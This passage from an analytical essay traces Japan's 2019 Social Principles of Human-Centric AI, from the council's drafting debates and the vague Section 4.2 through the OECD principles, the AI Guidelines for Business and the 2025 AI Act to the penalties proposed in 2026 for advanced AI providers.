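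The secretariat replied that the sentence already made privacy and security a condition. Kitano was more cautious, because the wording also had to fit Japan's position towards Europe, the United States, Britain and China before that year's G20 summit. He and Nakagawa thought the English version would need particular care. The members left the matter to be discussed by e-mail, and the final text says that people should be able to use data "effectively" across borders.

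The word "effectively" avoids the dispute but still has substance, because people can use data across borders without sending it abroad. A hospital in Osaka could keep its scans on its own computers and let researchers in Lyon send a model there to train it on them. This would probably not have satisfied BSA, which wanted the data itself to move freely, but the wording contains no promise that would break the privacy law.

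Members were also wary of two additions the secretariat had drafted. An anonymous organisation wanted a reference to trade secrets. Urakawa said even a company found it hard to tell which of its data were secret, and Nakagawa noted that the United States and China were already fighting over demands to disclose technology. BSA wanted the government to open more of its own data. Kitano said the government could not commit to this because the proposed sentence did not limit which data it covered. Neither addition reached the final text, although the exemption for trade secrets returned in the 2026 code.

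### Regulatory reform and the other six principles

The seventh principle ends by requiring the government to reform regulations that impede AI in every field. Kitano's objection to the sentence on open data applies here too, because the council did not limit which regulations it meant. One commenter wanted the whole principle deleted, arguing that innovation brings deregulation and insecure work, and so widens inequality.

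On one reading, the duty to pursue regulatory reform conflicts with the other six principles, because almost any safeguard can obstruct AI. A hospital could introduce diagnostic software sooner if it did not need patients' consent to use their records, and an employer could screen applicants more cheaply if it did not have to explain anything. The council made privacy and security a condition for sharing data, but not for regulatory reform. Kitano himself at one point called the reform *kisei teppai*, the abolition of regulations.

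On the other reading, there is no conflict, because the text uses the word "reform" and the seven principles should be read together. A rule that doctors must keep records on paper obstructs AI and does little to protect patients, so the government should change it. A consent rule also obstructs AI, but it protects privacy, which is the subject of the third principle. Reform might mean making consent easier to give and withdraw, or even adding a rule where uncertainty about the existing ones keeps hospitals from buying software.

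The second reading is better, since it makes little sense to adopt six principles and then tell the government to remove whatever puts them into practice. But it works best where the other principles are firm. The ban on infringing basic human rights clearly limits reform. The safeguards against manipulation are weaker, because the council called them only "desirable" but said the government "must" pursue reform. An official who wanted to scrap a rule against manipulative advertising could cite that difference in wording.

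The council had better wording available in JILIS's comment, which quoted an American government report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That report recommended lowering the costs of regulation and barriers to innovation without harming safety or market fairness. A similar condition would have removed most of the doubt. The English version softens the conflict differently, by giving the purpose of reform as "an efficient and beneficial society", while the Japanese version gives it as promoting the use of AI.

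### Comparison with the European draft

At the February meeting, the secretariat compared the seven principles with the European Union's draft ethics guidelines and found them broadly similar. But the European draft had no counterpart to fair competition or innovation, and the secretariat suggested that Japan present these two principles as its own contribution.

The comparison between the two documents is fair, but it does not show that Europe cared less about either subject. The European Union already had competition law and research programmes, and its experts were writing about what makes an AI system trustworthy. Japan's council was writing mainly for the state, which has to deal with markets, research and regulation. The claim to originality also holds only in comparison with the European draft. At the same meeting, the secretariat described an American executive order of 11 February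 2019 that called for technical breakthroughs, lower barriers and the protection of America's lead in AI from its adversaries.

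## What developers and businesses are asked to do

### What Section 4.2 says

Under Section 4.2, AI developers and business operators should base the R&D and Utilization Principles they write and follow on the document's three values and seven principles. The council says many countries, organisations and companies are already discussing such rules. It wants an international consensus soon, reached through open discussion and shared in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework" (the Cabinet Office's English version).

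That is the whole section. The council did not say which subjects a company's principles should cover, whether the company should publish them, or who would check that it complies. A car maker and a three-person start-up get the same request. A diagram near the front adds only that companies may write principles, guidelines, guidance or rules. A firm that sells recruitment software could promise to "value people in everything we do with AI" and rewrite the promise if it broke it, though it would be hard to show that it ever had.

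The council had several chances to be more specific. The Cabinet Office's minutes of 28 February 2019 show that the European Union's draft guidelines came with a checklist for putting them into practice, which the secretariat thought Japan could learn from. A member of the public suggested that companies use their existing management systems, and the secretariat drafted a reference to these. Miho Naganuma of NEC warned that readers would think of ISO standards and might suspect the government of planning one for AI. Kitano said such systems were one option, not a requirement, and the members cut the reference. IBM Japan asked for guidelines showing companies how much security work was enough given the cost, but the secretariat left that for later.

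According to the minutes of the December 2018 meeting, the working draft of Section 4.2 gave about six examples of principles for developers and businesses, though the minutes do not list them. Neither the draft published two weeks later nor the final text includes any examples. The minutes record no decision to remove them. The most likely reason for the removal is a remark by Kitano, who said that the seven principles already contained almost all the ideas in developers' rules. He thought it might be better for developers to write concrete principles of their own within that framework. Members then discussed other parts of the draft and left the final edit to Sudoh, Kitano and the secretariat.

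Kitano was right that the ideas overlap. But the seven principles mostly describe results for society, while a developer needs to know what to do before releasing a product. A programmer who reads that AI must not lead to unjust discrimination still does not know whether to test a system separately on men and women. Six examples would have given small firms a place to start without binding anyone.

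There was also less agreement on rules for developers than Kitano had suggested. Hori, who had just co-chaired a session on accountability at a G7 meeting in Montreal, told the December meeting that American industry participants were reluctant to account for how an AI system reaches its results. The Europeans thought the process could not be ignored.

### The OECD and G20 principles

The council soon got the international agreement it wanted. The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI in May 2019 (飯野, 2024, in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*). In June the G20, which Japan chaired that year, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Both sets are non-binding.

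Japan contributed to the OECD text through Sudoh and Hirano, who sat on the expert group that prepared it and presented the council's work there. Sudoh told the council that the United States had shown little enthusiasm at the group's first meeting but cooperated actively from the second, in November 2018. The group decided to write general principles and a separate set for policymakers.

This resembles the council's own division, except that the OECD wrote out principles for the people and organisations that develop and run AI, covering subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability, while the council left companies to write their own. A Japanese firm looking for a model for its R&D and Utilization Principles in the summer of 2019 could therefore get more help from the OECD's principles than from Section 4.2.

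### The argument over non-binding rules

Sudoh rejected *Nikkei*'s report that companies would face a legal duty of accountability. He compared the council's approach with the OECD's, saying it would develop best practice without binding anyone. He preferred a headline in another newspaper, the *Mainichi*, that put using AI ahead of regulating it. Hattori, of the Japan Medical Association, then asked whether the document was more like a constitution, a law or a guideline, and whether violating it could bring a real penalty as well as a moral one. Sudoh replied that it was a non-binding statement of ideals, and that he hoped others would write guidelines based on it.

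There were good reasons in 2018 to rely on companies' own rules rather than a law with penalties. The principles did not define AI, so a penalty would have been hard to apply. Sudoh said the council was writing for the present and the next few years. It expected to revise the text as the technology changed, and a company can change its own rules faster than a parliament can change a law.

The most serious objection is that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare but severe harm. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo raised it in a 2026 review in the journal *Risk Sciences*, which KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises. Frequent customer complaints give a shop a reason to fix a chatbot that gives bad advice. But a company whose model could help someone shut down a power grid may hear no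 complaints until someone does, and other people would then suffer most of the harm.

Wang and Yokoyama also explained why guidelines can constrain companies in Japan even without legal force. Ministries have long steered companies through recommendations, a practice called administrative guidance. Companies pay close attention to compliance and reputation, and business associations work closely with the ministries.

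In March 2026, for example, the health ministry sent the Japan Hospital Association a notice asking it to pass the government's new AI guideline on to its members. A hospital that ignores the guideline breaks no law, but most hospitals would probably at least read a document that their own association sent them at the request of the ministry that oversees them.

This only partly answers the objection, because it depends on a long relationship between a ministry and the companies it deals with. A foreign AI developer may have no such relationship and little to lose from a Japanese official's disapproval. By November 2026 a government working group had evidence that guidance was not always enough. According to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the group wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with official investigations. It did not name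 the businesses or say where they were based.

### Company principles

Some large companies and industry bodies acted before the council did. Keidanren published its AI strategy on 19 February 2019, more than five weeks before the government adopted the Social Principles. The strategy's five principles are using AI to achieve Society 5.0 and the Sustainable Development Goals, using it for a diverse society, making companies and society ready for AI, developing trustworthy AI of high quality, and promoting a proper understanding of AI.

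Kitano said that his task force had discussed developers' ethics but concentrated on how companies should use AI. The strategy's main tool is a table that sorts companies into five levels. A company at the lowest level understands little about AI and leaves its systems entirely to outside suppliers. At the highest level, all staff understand mathematics, data and AI, and the company's data is available in real time. Kitano described the table as a way to make companies more competitive. It is less useful to a manager who wants to know whether a system treats customers fairly.

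Fujitsu published five commitments on AI in March 2019, about two weeks before the Social Principles were adopted, and NEC followed with principles on AI and human rights in early April. One of Fujitsu's commitments is to emphasise transparency and accountability. Weeks earlier, it had objected to wording in the council's draft that seemed to oblige developers to explain their systems. The two positions are compatible, because a company that writes its own commitment also decides how much explanation is enough. For the same reason, a customer may get less from a company's principles than from a common rule. Salesforce told the council that it had created a post for an ethics officer and suggested that governments do the same.

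These are large companies with lawyers and researchers. Wang and Yokoyama found that small and medium-sized Japanese firms still lagged well behind large ones in using AI, partly because they lacked technical staff. Firms without the staff to install an AI system are unlikely to have the staff to write principles for it.

### From three guidelines to one

The government gradually supplied the detail that Section 4.2 lacks. The communications ministry had issued draft guidelines for AI development in July 2017, before the council existed. In August 2019, its AI Network Society panel added *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン*, on the use of AI. The economy ministry then published governance guidelines, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022. These explained how a company could put principles into practice by analysing risks, setting goals and building a management system, the idea that the council had cut from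 its own text.

A company that both built and used AI now had three documents from two ministries to consult. The ministries merged and updated them in the AI Guidelines for Business, which they published on 19 April 2024 after a month of public comment, according to 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). They promised to keep revising the guidelines, and version 1.1 followed in March 2025.

The guidelines are voluntary, but they apply to companies directly. Their ten guiding principles cover the same topics as the council's seven. The ministries separated safety from security and split the council's sixth principle into three.

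| Social Principles (2019) | AI Guidelines for Business | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric use | Human-centric use | Each business |
| Education and literacy | Education and literacy | Businesses together with society |
| Privacy | Privacy | Each business |
| Security | Safety; security | Each business |
| Fair competition | Fair competition | Businesses together with society |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Fairness; transparency; accountability | Each business |
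| Innovation | Innovation | Businesses together with society |

Four of the council's principles thus became tasks for every business, while the other three still depend largely on the state. A software company can train its own staff, but it cannot change what schools teach, police its rivals or reform regulations.

The guidelines are also easier to apply than Section 4.2 because they distinguish between developers, providers and business users, while Section 4.2 gives developers and businesses the same instruction. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, for example, the developer can examine the training data for bias, and the bank can make sure its staff do not use the scores for other purposes.

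### The AI Act and its guideline

In February 2025 a government study group (AI制度研究会) proposed keeping this mixture of guidelines and existing laws. In their summary, the group and its parent council (AI戦略会議) name the OECD's principles and the G7's Hiroshima guidelines as common points of reference. They also recommend that the government draw up a strategy, issue a guideline and investigate problems.

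Japan's parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says the Act is meant to promote innovation while dealing with risks, in a country that lags in developing and using AI and where many people worry about it. Article 16 lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then advise the businesses involved. But the Act sets no penalties for businesses that fail to meet their duties under it.

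The connection with the Social Principles is Article 13, under which the government issues a guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The Cabinet Office's outline of the guideline names the Social Principles and describes them as a basis for international norms that Japan drew up ahead of others. That gives Japan a little too much credit. The council finished before the OECD, and two of its members helped write the OECD's text, but the two bodies worked at the same time and learned from each other.

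The government's AI strategy headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025. A summary of the draft, also from the Cabinet Office, lists the same ten subjects as the AI Guidelines for Business and then sets out particular tasks for three groups:

- Businesses and research institutions set up governance for AI, are transparent with those affected, use technology to make systems safe, and show consideration for the owners of data.
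- National and local governments lead by using AI themselves, improve literacy, study how to govern AI, and account for their own use of it.
- Citizens learn about AI and use it responsibly.

In this guideline, the government finally described what Section 4.2 had left to each company. It also kept a duty of accountability for itself, which matters because a citizen cannot take her tax return to a different tax office. Fair competition is one of the ten subjects, but none of the three groups has a specific task relating to it. A small software firm that loses its customers to a dominant rival will get little help from the guideline and would have to turn to competition law.

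The Act also provides for a Basic Plan, which the government revises every year. The second plan, of July 2026, shifted the aim from getting people to try AI towards changing how organisations make decisions and arrange their work, according to KeAi Publishing. Cabinet Office slides from the same month similarly emphasise applying AI to social problems, concentrating on robots and specialised systems, and training people who can put AI to work. This continues the idea of the AI-Ready Society.

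### The proposed penalties

Four months later the government moved towards binding rules for the most capable systems. On 27 November 2026 an official panel outlined a bill to amend the AI Act that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a report by the news agency Jiji, said the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Providers would also have to report serious incidents, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which cites the news agency Kyodo.

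According to 日本時事新聞, the working group's draft of 18 November covers AI that could play a central part in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers would have to make such systems safe, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The government could recommend measures and then order them. The rules would also apply to foreign services with enough users in Japan.

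A provider would face a penalty only for defying the government or failing to report, not for weak safeguards alone. Suppose a model turns out to be good at finding ways into hospital computers, and its provider has done little to prevent this. The government could demand information and order the provider to act, and could penalize it only if it refused. If criminals used the model before any official knew of the problem, the provider would have to report the attack but would face no penalty under these rules for having let it happen.

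The draft therefore only partly meets the objection about rare, severe harm. Unlike voluntary rules, it gives the government a way to learn of a danger early and insist on a remedy. But it does less to make providers careful before the government intervenes. Direct penalties would do more, though the law would then have to specify what counts as adequate safety, which companies and governments are still working out. The working group had not yet decided how capable a system must be to fall under the rules. It noted in its papers that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, while California and other American states set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

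Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties on companies before they release their AI. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to work the same way wherever a provider was based, because otherwise the burden would fall on companies in Japan.

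According to 日本時事新聞, the working group justified the new duties by citing growing fears of misuse and the laws in Europe and California. Neither that account nor Jiji's report mentions the Social Principles. Still, the bill would be compatible with them. The council asked for a non-binding framework when it wrote about sharing companies' principles internationally, but it did not rule out legislation at home. The security principle also covers deliberate attacks. The working group kept much of the council's approach, too. It thought regulating the development and use of AI as such was inappropriate, and it would leave most other risks to existing laws and guidelines.
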